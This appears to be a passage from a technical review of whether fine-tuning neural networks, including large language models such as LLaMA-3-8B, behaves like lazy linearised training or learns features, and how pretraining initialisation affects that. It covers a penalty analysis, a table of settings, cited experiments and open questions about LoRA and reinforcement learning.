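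If the new coefficient β_i is much smaller than m_i, its penalty is about β_i²/(2m_i), as in lazy training. If β_i is much larger, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to |β_i|, which favours solutions that use few features. The penalty also falls as m_i grows, and m_i grows with b_i, so fine-tuning is biased towards features that pretraining already used.

The table gives m_i for c = 0.01, for a feature with b_i = 1 and for one that pretraining didn't use.

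| s | γ | m_i, used feature | m_i, unused feature | Fine-tuning when the new coefficients are about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 102 | 100 | Lazy; pretraining has little effect |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Learns features; pretraining has no effect |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 0.05 | Reuses pretrained features almost unchanged |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.014 | Reuses pretrained features and refines them |

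A large m_i makes a pretrained feature easier to reuse but also makes training lazy for that feature. Starting pretraining with small first-layer weights gives a compromise, which works best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features.

In pretraining, s affects only how the network divides the function it learns between its layers, not which function it learns, so you can't tell from a pretrained model's accuracy whether its fine-tuning will be lazy. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialisation settings also affected generalisation after fine-tuning in residual networks on small images and in transformers on modular arithmetic. Neither experiment used a large pretrained language model.

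### Larger language models

There is little evidence about models with billions of weights. Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which generate text, but used them only to test the condition number. Meterez and colleagues' linearised language model predicted the last tenth of pretraining well, but it had only 150 million weights and its training data didn't switch to a new task.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, provide some evidence from LLaMA-3-8B. The average drift of the weights during fine-tuning stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights, and they cite this as a reason to use the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. But they don't use the drift to show that the outputs followed the linearised model. As in wide networks, small movements can add up to a large distance. If eight billion weights each moved by 0.001, the weight vector would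 move about 89. The SST-2 results also show that weight movement and the output gap can change in opposite directions.

Their kernel analysis suggests that in a model that reads text from left to right, later positions carry the richest training signal because they have access to more of the input. Kowsher and Chen therefore computed gradients only through the last 100 to 500 positions. This matched or beat fine-tuning through the whole sequence in nearly all their tests, and reduced total memory use by up to 19%. The result is compatible with linear fine-tuning but doesn't require it, since later positions also have access to more context in a nonlinear model. Kowsher and Chen treat the kernel as a guide to design, not an exact description of training.

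A direct test at this scale would put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, or train the linearised model separately, and then compare its outputs with the real model's on new text. The test would need to cover both full fine-tuning and LoRA, because LoRA's theoretical guarantee applies only when full fine-tuning is lazy.

In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the model generates its own training examples, so the data changes as its weights change, a difficulty none of these experiments addresses. Even if the model's tangent features stayed fixed, training would not be a regression on a fixed dataset, and the closed-form solution wouldn't apply.
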